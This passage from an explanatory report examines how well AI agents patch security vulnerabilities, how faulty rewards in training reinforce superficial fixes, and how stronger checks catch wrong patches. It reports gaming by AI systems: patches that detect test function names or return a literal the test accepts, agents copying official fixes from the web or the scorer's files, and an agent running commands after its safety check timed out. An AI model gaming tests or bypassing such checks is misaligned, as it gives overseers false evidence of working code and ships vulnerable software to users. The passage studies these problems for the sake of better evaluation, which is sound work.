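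Newer models have done better on the contest's flaws. Team Atlanta, the group that built Atlantis, repeated the experiment in early 2026. Its *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best combinations of agent and model correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from Claude Code's 33. About 80% of their accepted patches were correct, compared with 62% in the earlier experiment. The weakest combination correctly repaired about 36 flaws, and around 60% of its accepted patches were correct.

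A false discovery rate of 20% is well below the rates in the three studies described earlier. The choice of flaws probably explains some of the difference, since Team Atlanta says this set covers a broad range of projects and vulnerability types, whereas PATCHBENCH selects flaws with misleading crash stacks. DARPA has also been releasing the contest's challenges, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

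### The 1Password study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a much bleaker result. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by its researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. Developers had disclosed all six between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes. The researchers chose hard cases, in which the official patch had to change several files, functions or code paths.

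Each model attempted each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts for every combination of nine prompts and three working arrangements. The prompts imitated developers with different styles and levels of knowledge, some of whom had misunderstood the bug. In one arrangement the model had to produce its patch in one go, in another it could use a validator to check and improve its work, and in the third it explored freely. Of the 6,480 attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

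1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the outcomes:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Repaired the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked access to the dangerous code without removing it. For example, Spring AI, a Java library, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models' patches often neutralised selected characters in the input before it reached that component. An attacker may find a character that the patch overlooked, so a sound repair would replace the component with a restricted one that can't run arbitrary code.

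ChatGPT and Claude produced most of these verdicts. Each model graded every patch, including its own, and the researchers averaged the two grades and sent disagreements to people. They used both models because the two differed systematically in how they graded their own patches. The 26.0% is therefore an average of two graders' opinions rather than a count of patches that passed a fixed test. Model judges have proved unreliable on similar tasks, although these graders could compare each patch with the official fix.

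### Trail of Bits' reply

Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, responded on 15 September with a post calling the benchmark misleading. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, and others forbade them to test their work. The researchers also left the models on their default reasoning settings, although higher ones were available. After excluding cases where an agent seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

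The misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low success rate, though the objection to them is fair. According to 1Password, 31% of patches were clean when the prompts contained carefully checked, correct guidance, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. Dropping every misleading prompt would therefore raise the headline figure by about five percentage points.

The ban on testing is a more serious problem, because results from an agent that can't build the program or replay the exploit are poor evidence of what current tools achieve. 1Password has since conceded that its constraints may have limited the results. It argues that real developers could plausibly work under them, and says the next question is whether stronger verification would change the outcome.

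*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical blog post from flyingpenguin, points out that the study has no human baseline. The study did look at human maintainers' first fixes in two projects, and both were defective by the blog's account. Two cases prove very little, but the criticism is reasonable because developers' fixes for complex flaws are often incomplete, and nobody knows how many of these six flaws human programmers would have patched cleanly.

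Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors in the FLAWED paper and objects that it claimed there was very little earlier work without citing even Meta's AutoPatchBench. These faults suggest carelessness, but they don't show that the paper's figures are wrong.

Each company had something to gain. The study was the first project of 1Password's new research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, and brought the unit wide publicity. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project that uses AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and the 1Password paper had criticised two of that project's patches. The dispute may also have been partly personal, since Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, says Trail of Bits was the previous employer of all three 1Password authors.

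### Why 26% and 86% can both be right

The two percentages measure different things. Trail of Bits counted patches that stopped one known exploit, which is the PoV step of the basic check. 1Password's graders checked whether a patch closed every known way to exploit the flaw, left the program's behaviour alone and added no new vulnerability. The cap at 100 on the note server would count as a success by Trail of Bits' measure but a failure by 1Password's.

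On PATCHBENCH, a similar change of check lowered the agents' average from 83% to 45%. If the patches in Trail of Bits' count failed stronger checks at the same rate, about 47% of the 3,067 would be correct. This rough comparison suggests that the choice of check accounts for around two thirds of the gap between 86% and 26%. The harder flaws, the restrictions on the agents and the model graders could explain the rest.

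The samples also differ in size, since Trail of Bits' 3,067 patches are about half as many as 1Password's 6,080. The raw counts don't conflict. About 2,800 patches in 1Password's first two rows repaired the flaw without adding another, which is more than the 2,634 that Trail of Bits found to block the exploit. Someone could measure how often the two methods disagree only by applying both to the same patches, which is possible because 1Password has released all 6,480 patches and its grading software.

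Neither figure describes AI patches in general. Wheeler notes that the study clearly stated its restriction to complex vulnerabilities, but that news summaries often omitted it. For example, the headline of eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* leaves it out. 1Password was partly to blame, since its research unit's web page says that 54% of "AI-generated patches" fail or do harm, without mentioning complexity there.

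1Password updated the work in October. In December, Yamashita (2026), writing on the Japanese news site ITmedia, cited the paper under a narrower title that begins "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", which better describes what the researchers tested. They tested only six flaws, and success rates varied widely among them, so a different six could easily have changed the average substantially, however many attempts the models made at each.

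### What maintainers accepted

Maintainers decide whether a patch goes into a real project, and there are few figures on what they do with AI-written ones. The clearest come from Patch the Planet, in which dozens of Trail of Bits engineers worked with open-source maintainers and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), they filed 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training site, reported that maintainers had merged 37 of the 64 pull requests by 29 June, a week after the announcement.

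That is 58%, and the final share may be higher, because maintainers often take longer than a week or two to respond. The figure isn't comparable with benchmark success rates, because it measures people working with AI rather than a model on its own. Experienced engineers worked on these changes before maintainers saw them, and could drop the bad ones.

A merge also doesn't prove that a patch is correct, as the faulty plexus-utils check showed. A refusal is equally hard to interpret. The maintainers of freenginx, a version of the nginx web server, declined a Trail of Bits patch and wrote their own, but flyingpenguin says their replacement had a bug that let a client crash the server.

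Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, across ten projects, and patched 12 of them. The organisers arranged for the maintainers to receive reports of all 25. The 12 patches had passed only the contest's checks, and maintainers could still prefer a different fix.

1Password's researchers think that reviewing such patches may take more work than it saves. In a passage Wheeler quotes, they argue that anyone who understands a program well enough to be confident that a complex patch is right could usually have written one. An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation, so nearly all of the expense is in the review. At a success rate of 26%, a reviewer would read about four patches for each clean one. The argument is weaker for simple flaws, because a reviewer can confirm a one-line bounds check in minutes. In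 Patch the Planet, the engineers also did much of the review before the maintainers had to.

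## What wrong rewards do in training

When a training run accepts a wrong patch, the algorithm makes the model more likely to write similar patches. The next round of attempts then contains more of them, and they earn more rewards. Le and colleagues warn that every false pass teaches a model to write similar superficial patches. If a benchmark accepts the same patch, the published score is slightly too high, but the model doesn't change and anyone who finds the mistake can correct the score.

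How far this goes depends mainly on how often superficial patches pass compared with real repairs.

### Two strategies and one check

Suppose a model has two strategies for memory errors. It can try to find and repair the root cause, or it can add a check where the program crashed. Assume that every flaw is like the one in mruby, so a crash-site check is always wrong. Attempts at a root-cause fix pass the basic check 70% of the time, because they change more of the program and sometimes break the build or a regression test. Crash-site checks pass 95% of the time. At the start of training, the model chooses the root-cause fix 80% of the time.

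A simple rule for training is that each update multiplies the odds of a strategy by the exponential of its lead in pass rate. Crash-site checks lead by 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so each update multiplies their odds by exp(0.25), or about 1.28. They start at 1 to 4:

odds of a crash-site check after t updates = 0.25 × exp(0.25 × t)

The two strategies are equally likely when t = ln 4 ÷ 0.25, or after about 5.5 updates. After 12 updates, the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of the crash-site check, so the model chooses it about 83% of the time.

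Now suppose the scorer also runs additional PoVs, and crash-site checks pass this stricter scoring only 40% of the time. They now trail by 0.30, so each update multiplies their odds by exp(−0.30), or about 0.74.

| Updates | Crash-site checks, trained on the basic check | Attempts that pass the basic check | Crash-site checks, trained on the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 20% |
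| 3 | 35% | 79% | 9% |
| 6 | 53% | 83% | 4% |
| 9 | 70% | 88% | 2% |
| 12 | 83% | 91% | 0.7% |

In the first run, the pass rate rises from 75% to 91% over 12 updates, while the share of attempts that repair the flaw falls from 56% to 12%. A developer who watched only the reward would miss this fall. The false discovery rate rises from 25% to 87%, so measuring it only before training would have given little warning.

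The example is simplified. A real model can get better at a strategy as well as choose it more often, and if training raised the pass rate of root-cause fixes above 95%, the drift would reverse. For many real flaws, the crash site is also a sensible place to edit. The size of each update is arbitrary, so "12 updates" doesn't correspond to any number of real training steps. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which could stop the drift partway.

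Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a related rule from the training method that compares each attempt with others on the same task. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and errors in the reward only slow this down. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

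If we again assume that every correct patch passes, J for the basic check on PVBench is about 0.73 overall and about 0.33 for PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4. But a bad strategy can spread even while J is positive. Suppose that in the example every root-cause attempt that failed the check really was wrong. Correct patches would then always pass, 43% of wrong ones would pass, and J would start at +0.57. J would stay positive throughout training, and crash-site checks would still take over.

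The difference arises because Rad and colleagues treat each way of answering as either right or wrong, so training can favour the right ones directly. In the example, training can only favour looking for the root cause, and that attempt can still fail.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

Some models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one, researchers trained a Qwen model on mathematics after flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped only 30%.

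Wrongly accepting an answer also did more harm than wrongly rejecting one. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At the same J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

A weak test accepts the same wrong answer every time, so random errors are a poor model of it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors by training models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The right answer was always known, so they could deliberately introduce an error into the scorer and track its effect exactly.

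One faulty scorer accepted any answer that contained "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word but still mostly reasoned correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a sound scorer. Another accepted any answer that contained "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up the program's output, and its accuracy fell below 1%. The second fault did more damage because the habit it rewarded replaced the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

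A third scorer accepted answers close to the right one, somewhat like accepting a partial repair. By about the fiftieth step it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every attempt earned the same reward, the model had little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues found that a scorer that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes, yet training with it could collapse. The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the outcome, which was better predicted by how much a behaviour raised the reward and how often the model already showed that behaviour before training.

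These faults were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested ordinary ones using MBPP, a public collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and another project added roughly a hundred more to each. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on the original tests and another on the additional ones, using the same exercises and amount of computing, and repeated the comparison five times.

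The copy trained on the weak tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward. On exercises that neither copy had seen, it did only 0.2 points worse, and the gap is at most about 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded but that failed the additional tests, and found that 48% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the additional tests.

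Zhang argues that training mostly selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. Untrained models made the same mistakes, and the share of wrong programs among those rewarded was about the same at the start and end of training. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get equal rewards, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. Wrong programs received all the reward only in groups where no correct program passed, which made up 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The wrong programs also had little in common. All 55 from the largest recurring source of false passes were different, so there was no single pattern to reinforce.

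The result is encouraging, but Zhang limits it to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and 400 training steps. A more capable model trained for longer could still learn a habit that earns wrong rewards across many tasks.

### Wrong patches in real training sets

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, since revised) measured how often the tests used to train coding models accept wrong patches, mostly on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the issue report, the tests for the bug and the first lines of the reference patch, and had to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem.

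A task counted as vulnerable only if some patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch, since an attacker might pass the tests by accidentally writing a correct patch. To compare their behavior, a second model wrote a script that ran each passing patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs. By this standard, 11 tasks, or 22%, were vulnerable. The June version had reported 29%, but three of its tasks turned out to accept only the correct fix.

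Some of the attacks were blatant. One patch checked the call stack and changed the program's behaviour only if it found the names of two test functions there. Another was supposed to convert binary data to bytes but always returned the literal text `memoryview`, which the test happened to accept.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the tests accepted a wrong patch on an average of 58% of tasks, which fell to 32% when the attacker couldn't see the reference patch. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It shows how often a model could get a wrong patch accepted, which may be more often than a model in training would try to.

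The audit also had a model write new tests to catch the wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. One required a function to decode text, although the function was documented as encoding it. A scorer that used these tests would have stopped rewarding correct patches.

A model that judged whether the new tests worked was little help, because 30 of its 61 checkable approvals were wrong. After the researcher discarded tests that failed on the reference patch, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases, each time approving a test that the wrong patch also passed. In one run, only one of the seven vulnerable tasks the judge marked as repaired had been repaired.

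Wrong patches have also reached real training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 recorded repair attempts that had passed their tests. The audit ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on at least one case described in the issue. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in list order, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. In two other public collections, the figures were 5.4% and 2.3%. Models made all of these judgements, and no person checked them.

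Some of the wrong patches in the training data contained security flaws. One let a login service issue access tokens without requiring an encrypted connection. Another set a cookie for every subdomain of a website when the setting was supposed to prevent that. Neither task was to fix a vulnerability, but the tests rewarded code that would have introduced one.

The audit does not cover any effect these patches had on the models. Even a small share of bad examples can matter in some conditions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on recorded attempts, 1.2% of which cheated. The researchers then trained the models with rewards in a setting where they could overwrite the tests. Two began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

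### What is known about security patches

Researchers haven't yet measured what wrong rewards do to a model trained to patch security flaws. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training experiments on faulty rewards for agents that work on whole projects. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The vulnerability-repair models described earlier learned from similarity scores or a judge's ratings. The *MiMo-V2.6* team did train on executed attacks, and warns that both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections corrupt training, but its model was trained to write PoVs rather than patches.

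Researchers have good measurements of the conditions that would make the problem likely. In most benchmark tests, between a third and a half of accepted patches were wrong, and agents already tend to patch near the crash. For example, Shen and colleagues found that on the 92 SEC-bench tasks developers had fixed outside the crash stack, 64% of Codex's patches still edited a function on the stack and blocked the PoV.

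A crash-site check looks easy to reinforce by the two measures that Egashira and colleagues found useful, because models already use it often and it nearly always stops the PoV. It also works the same way on many flaws, unlike the unrelated mistakes in Zhang's exercises. The habit could spread even if the reward didn't mention crash sites. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how training can amplify a trait that the reward doesn't target. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it is associated with success. The paper's estimates closely tracked the changes observed in language models during training.

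In PVBench, 195 flaws had at least one accepted patch, and for 59 of them (30%), every accepted patch failed the developers' tests. Training on one of these flaws with the basic check would probably have rewarded only patches that fail those tests. The corresponding figure in Zhang's experiment was 12% of groups, although the two samples are very different.

However, looking near the crash is often right, and a model trained on varied flaws might learn when it isn't. Training could also make root-cause repairs more reliable, a possibility the two-strategy example excludes. The basic check would probably reinforce some superficial patching, but there is no evidence on how much. Repeating Zhang's comparison with security patches would help. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same flaws, one rewarded for patches that pass the basic check and the other for patches that also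 pass the developers' tests, and then try new PoVs on each copy's patches.

### Correct patches that earn nothing

If a scorer rejects every attempt at a task, a group-based method learns nothing from them, which wastes the computing time. If it rejects only some of the correct attempts, training pushes the model away from whatever the rejected ones had in common.

Wrong rewards could punish good practice. In the Fiber case, the agent repaired the flaw and extended an existing test to cover the new behaviour, but Le and colleagues' scorer wrongly failed the patch because the developers' own test changed the same lines.

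Suppose eight attempts all repair this flaw, and four of them also update that test file. Without the fix that Le and colleagues later made, those four would get a reward of 0 and the others would get 1. The mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, so training would give the four attempts with better tests a weight of −1 and the other four +1. After enough such tasks, the model might stop writing tests where maintainers expect to find them. Such collisions affected about 32% of the bugs in one full run, so the effect could be large.

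Time limits can do similar damage. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code was taking far too long on some projects, although each command finished in under a second when they ran it by hand. The agent was sending every command to a second model for a safety check before running it. The test setup had no connection to that model, so each request timed out after about two minutes, and the agent then ran the command anyway. These delays penalised attempts that ran many commands, which large projects often require. In training, they would favour agents that explored and tested less.

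Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that models adapt to consistent false rejections without losing much ability. When Egashira and colleagues' scorer rejected correct sums written in a particular format, the model dropped the format, then learned almost as well as usual. When the scorer rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. A repair agent could likewise keep writing correct patches but drop a practice that the scorer wrongly penalised. That would be less dangerous than learning to leave flaws in place, but maintainers would still receive worse work.

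### Fixes the agent finds

A patch can be correct and still earn its reward for the wrong reason. Most training tasks use old flaws, because these come with PoVs and known fixes, and an agent may be able to find the fix without working out what went wrong. Le and colleagues recorded three ways in which Claude Code did this:

- **On the web.** The task was a flaw in xz, a compression library for Go. The agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests, and the last of them fetched the developers' fix. It then made the same change and cited the page.
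- **In the project's history.** The description of a flaw in bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, mentioned that an earlier bug had returned. The agent searched the record of past changes for that bug, found the change it needed and copied it almost line for line.
- **In the scorer's own files.** For a flaw in PHP, the agent could read the folder where the scorer kept its data. A settings file there gave the location of the developers' patch, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

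A stricter test of the patch won't solve this problem, since a copied fix can pass every test. Training would reward searching for an existing fix, which doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The bluemonday case is less clear-cut because, as Le and colleagues point out, a human developer would also look up how the earlier bug was repaired, and that skill remains useful on new flaws.

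Their own setup deletes the project's history and turns off the agent's web tools. An agent that can run commands can still download files without those tools, so the container's network connection has to be restricted too. The scorer's files belong where the agent can't read them. These precautions are not yet common. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six kept the full project history. Two confined the agent to a restricted workflow without internet access, but none blocked the network connection itself.

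### Fixes the model remembers

A model can still draw on its original training data after its network access is cut off. Shen and colleagues estimated how often this matters by comparing AI patches for SEC-bench with the developers' patches. Their similarity score ignores comments and the wording of messages, treats added and deleted lines separately, and compares the surrounding code. They counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1.

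| Model | Model given only the relevant code | Model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The average was 11% without agent tools and 25% with them. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the project, which helps the model recall the fix. But an agent can also test its patch and try again, so more of its patches may resemble the developers' simply because more of them are right. The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers can't confirm that any particular patch came from memory.

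If a model recalls the fix in every attempt at a task, all the rewards are equal and a group-based method provides no training signal. If it recalls the fix only sometimes, training reinforces the attempts that did. Either way, the reward is weak evidence of whether the model can repair an unfamiliar flaw.

To make recall less useful, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into new surroundings when they built PATCHBENCH:

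1. They reversed the developers' patch, which gave them a change that puts the flaw back.
2. They searched for the newest version of the project in which that change still worked, and applied it there.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it did. They renamed variables, swapped the two sides of comparisons, rearranged loops and blocks, and made other changes such as moving a condition into a separate function.
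4. They prepared a new reference patch to match.

In the note server, `n` might become `len` and `msg_size` might become `total`. A model that had memorised the line `if (n > msg_size - 1) return -1;` could no longer paste it in, because neither name would exist.

On the rewritten tasks, the share of patches that looked memorised fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that agents were no longer copying old patches, but weaker evidence that memorisation had stopped helping, since a model could have learned from the old patch that a length needs checking and written the check with the new names. The tasks also came from a different collection and included only flaws whose fixes lay outside the crash stack, which may account for part of the drop.

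The rewriting would suit training as well as testing, because researchers can apply it to newly discovered flaws and produce several versions of each. But Shen and colleagues had to repair some of the rewritten code by hand, and they inspected the reference patch for each of their 213 tasks. Researchers would have to automate much more of this process to train a model on thousands of flaws.

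## Stronger checks and what they still miss

Rewriting old flaws stops a model from copying a fix it remembers, but it doesn't help the basic check recognise a wrong fix. Developers can strengthen the check by attacking the patched program again, comparing its behaviour with a trusted version's, or trying to prove that the failure is impossible. Each approach catches wrong patches that the basic check accepts, though reviewers still find mistakes in the patches that pass.

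### Attacking each new patch

P2PATCH is the system in which one agent attacks a program and another repairs it. Iranmanesh and colleagues designed it so that every patch becomes the next target. A run has these steps:

1. The attacking agent receives the type of weakness and the relevant places in the code. It has three attempts to write a PoV that works on the original program. If it fails, the run ends without a patch.
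2. The patching agent edits the program until it blocks that PoV, with at most two corrections.
3. The attacking agent gets the patched program and looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. A separate control program runs the proposed attack, so neither agent decides whether it worked.
4. If the attack works, it becomes a permanent requirement. The patching agent must now block both the new attack and the first PoV. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to four times.
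5. The control program replays the other attacks found along the way and runs the regression tests.

On the note server, the first patch might be the cap at 100. The attacking agent could then send the number 50 with three letters. If the patching agent only added `n == 50` to its condition, the attack would still work with 49. This would continue until the patch compared `n` with the size of the message, or the rounds ran out.

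The researchers ran P2PATCH on their 101 vulnerabilities, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 runs (41%), the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked the first PoV. Later patches were not clearly harder to beat. The agent beat 41 of 99 patches in the first round, 15 of 41 in the second, 8 of 15 in the third and 4 of 8 in the fourth. Some of these 68 bypasses may be near-duplicates, because the control program rejected exact repeats but didn't check whether attacks differed in substance.

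To test whether the final patches were better, Iranmanesh and colleagues used held-out PoVs, the 390 attack inputs they had written by hand and shown to neither agent. The official fixes block 324 of the 390. The table shows the average share that the patches blocked per flaw, counting flaws with no accepted patch as 0.

| | One repair pass, no PoV | With the first PoV | With the attack rounds too |
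|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the official fix blocks (101 flaws) | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Attacks the official fix lets through (40 flaws) | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

The gains came from a minority of flaws. In the first row, the full system beat the single pass on 17 flaws, did worse on three and tied on 81. The effect of the first PoV was too small to distinguish from chance, but the attack rounds produced a clear gain and never lowered a score. Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds. The full system cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, and the single pass cost $0.45.

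Running more attacks can't expose a patch that blocks too much, so two people also reviewed every patch that had passed the automatic checks. They looked for unintended changes in behaviour, weakened security logic and new risks, among other things. They rejected only one of Haiku's patches. When GPT-5.6-luna was used for both roles, they rejected 26 of 92 patches, all of which had passed the attack replays and the regression tests.

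### What a failed attack proves

The attacking agent can miss a gap in a patch, so its failure to find a bypass doesn't prove the patch is complete. In P2PATCH's results, 22 of the 98 accepted patches failed to block at least one held-out attack that the official fix blocks. Only four runs ended because they ran out of rounds, so for at least 18 of those 22 patches, the agent's final search had found no bypass.

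One of the 101 flaws was in Hutool, a Java library, and let an archive write files outside its destination folder. The first PoV used one route to the flaw, and the patching agent closed that route. The attacking agent found no other route, so the patching agent never revised its patch. That patch blocked one of the five held-out attacks, while the single-pass patch, written without a PoV, had blocked four.

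The searches were also short. In the published pseudocode, the search ends as soon as a proposed attack fails. In the four runs that reached the limit, the agent found a bypass in the last round, and nobody attacked the patch written in response. The pseudocode also has a small gap after the final regression tests. If they fail, the patching agent may edit the program again, but the control program then rechecks only the first PoV. A scorer should replay every known attack after the last edit.

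Whether a bypass is found depends on the attacker as well as the patch. Across four models, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%. GLM 5.2 had the highest share, yet its final patches also did best on the held-out attacks, blocking 92.1% of those in the table's first row and 79.5% in the second. A low number of bypasses can therefore mean that the attacker is weak. If the same model writes the patch and attacks it, it may also overlook the same routes in both roles.

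Rewarding each patch based on a fresh search for bypasses would be noisy, because the same patch could pass one search and fail the next. A confirmed bypass is much more useful, because a scorer can replay it with little compute against every later patch for that flaw.

### Comparing behaviour with a reference

Searching for attacks reveals little about whether the program still gives the right answers. When the training tasks are old flaws, those answers can come from running the program with the reference patch. PATCHBENCH makes this comparison on harmless inputs, and most of the changes in behaviour it found caused no sanitizer error. Shen and colleagues report that 95.7% of the agents' patches introduced no new sanitizer error on those inputs, but only 79.9% passed the project's tests and 75.5% produced the same outputs as the reference version.

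The designer has to decide what to compare. Meta's AutoPatchBench compares the state of individual functions while the program runs. Shen and colleagues object that two equally good patches can reach the same result through different intermediate states. So they compare only the program's final output, which requires adapting the harness to record it.

A reference patch could also supply the expected output for each PoV, whereas PATCHBENCH checks only for sanitizer errors. Yu and colleagues found scripts in projects including PHP, LLVM and libxml2 that run a PoV on the repaired program and save the output as a test. A training designer could do the same for every PoV a fuzzer finds. Comparing a generated patch's output with the saved output would catch the generated `range()` patch. As with developers' tests, the comparison should ignore differences in wording that the program's specification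 allows.

For a newly discovered flaw, a scorer has to use the weaker comparison with the vulnerable program. In the mruby case, this comparison would favour the AI agent's incorrect patch over the developers' fix, because the agent's patch kept the vulnerable version's faulty behaviour on calls whose first argument was a real array, while the developers' fix corrected it.

Such a comparison can still flag differences that a person should review. It is risky only if the patch automatically loses its reward whenever a difference appears.

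### What reviewers found in patches that passed

Researchers have read the patches that survived some of these stronger checks. The table shows how many they judged wrong.

| Study | What the patches had passed | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Basic check, then 12 hours of fuzzing per bug | 57 of 305 (19%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Basic check, then developers' tests | 172 of 1,702 (10%) |
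| Shen and colleagues, Codex | All of PATCHBENCH's checks | about 9 of 126 (7.1%) |
| Shen and colleagues, Atlantis | All of PATCHBENCH's checks | about 7 of 103 (6.8%) |

The rows can't be used to rank the checks, because they cover different flaws and define "wrong" differently. In PATCHBENCH, the wrong patches that the automatic checks missed left part of the root cause in place and changed the surrounding state in ways that none of the test inputs revealed. If every patch the checks rejected was wrong, they still caught 81 of the 90 wrong patches among the 207 Codex patches that blocked the original PoV.

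Between 8% and 15% of Yu and colleagues' patches got around a check in the program, depending on the combination of tool and model. Some of these tricks would pass one kind of validation but not another. On the note server, for example, a patch that enlarged every buffer to 256 bytes would pass all of PATCHBENCH's checks, because no PoV would trigger the sanitizer and harmless messages would get the usual replies. The same patch would fail a developer's test that required an error in reply to the PoV.

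Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what fuzzing adds. Their agent Kumushi and OpenAI's Codex each tried to fix 178 bugs, together producing 349 patches that passed the basic check. Attack inputs from 12 hours of fuzzing eliminated 44 of these. Reviewers then judged that 57 of the remaining 305 only treated a symptom.

The reviewers were graduate students with at least a year's experience of vulnerability research. Three of them labelled each patch, and the majority decided. Any two agreed on 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's, which is good but leaves room for error. The reviewers also didn't have to show that anyone could attack the 57 patches, so some of those patches may be safe in practice.

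### Deriving a condition from the crash

All the checks so far depend on which inputs someone tries. *Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes ExtractFix, a tool that instead uses a single crash to work out a condition that would prevent the same crash on every input.

Suppose the note server used two bytes for each character, and the first byte of a message gave the number of characters:

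```c
    size_t n = msg[0];             /* number of characters */
    size_t bytes = 2 * n;          /* two bytes for each */
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, bytes);   /* the over-read happens here */
```

The PoV declares 200 characters but supplies only a few. ExtractFix would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Write down the broken rule.** The sanitizer reports that the copy read past the end of a buffer. A ready-made template turns this into a condition that must hold at the copy: `bytes <= msg_size - 1`.
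2. **Choose a repair site.** The tool looks for earlier statements that affect the values in the condition or decide whether the copy runs. Here it might choose the point just after the first line.
3. **Push the condition back.** Between that point and the copy, the program sets `bytes` to `2 * n`. Replacing `bytes` with `2 * n` gives the condition that must hold at the repair site: `2 * n <= msg_size - 1`.
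4. **Find a patch.** The tool searches for a small edit that makes this condition true whenever the program continues to the copy.

A suitable patch is:

```c
    if (2 * n > msg_size - 1) return -1;
```

The number 200 appears nowhere in it. Step 3 computes what logicians call the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition at one point in a program that guarantees another condition later. The relationship is usually written with the conditions in braces on either side of the code:

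{2n ≤ msg_size − 1}  bytes = 2 * n  {bytes ≤ msg_size − 1}

If the left-hand condition holds before the statement runs, the right-hand one holds afterwards.

Gao and colleagues describe a bug in Coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools. A function fills a buffer by copying a pattern, doubling the length of the copy each time. For a 13-byte buffer, the last copy read from and wrote to overlapping memory, which the C function `memcpy` doesn't allow. ExtractFix derived the condition `size <= 2 * i`, where `i` is the number of bytes already filled, and changed the loop's test from `i < size / 2` to `i <= size / 2`. This repair is equivalent to the developers' own. An earlier tool, Fix2Fit, kept the faulty test and added an exception for `i == 6`, which fixes the 13-byte case but still fails for a 7-byte buffer.

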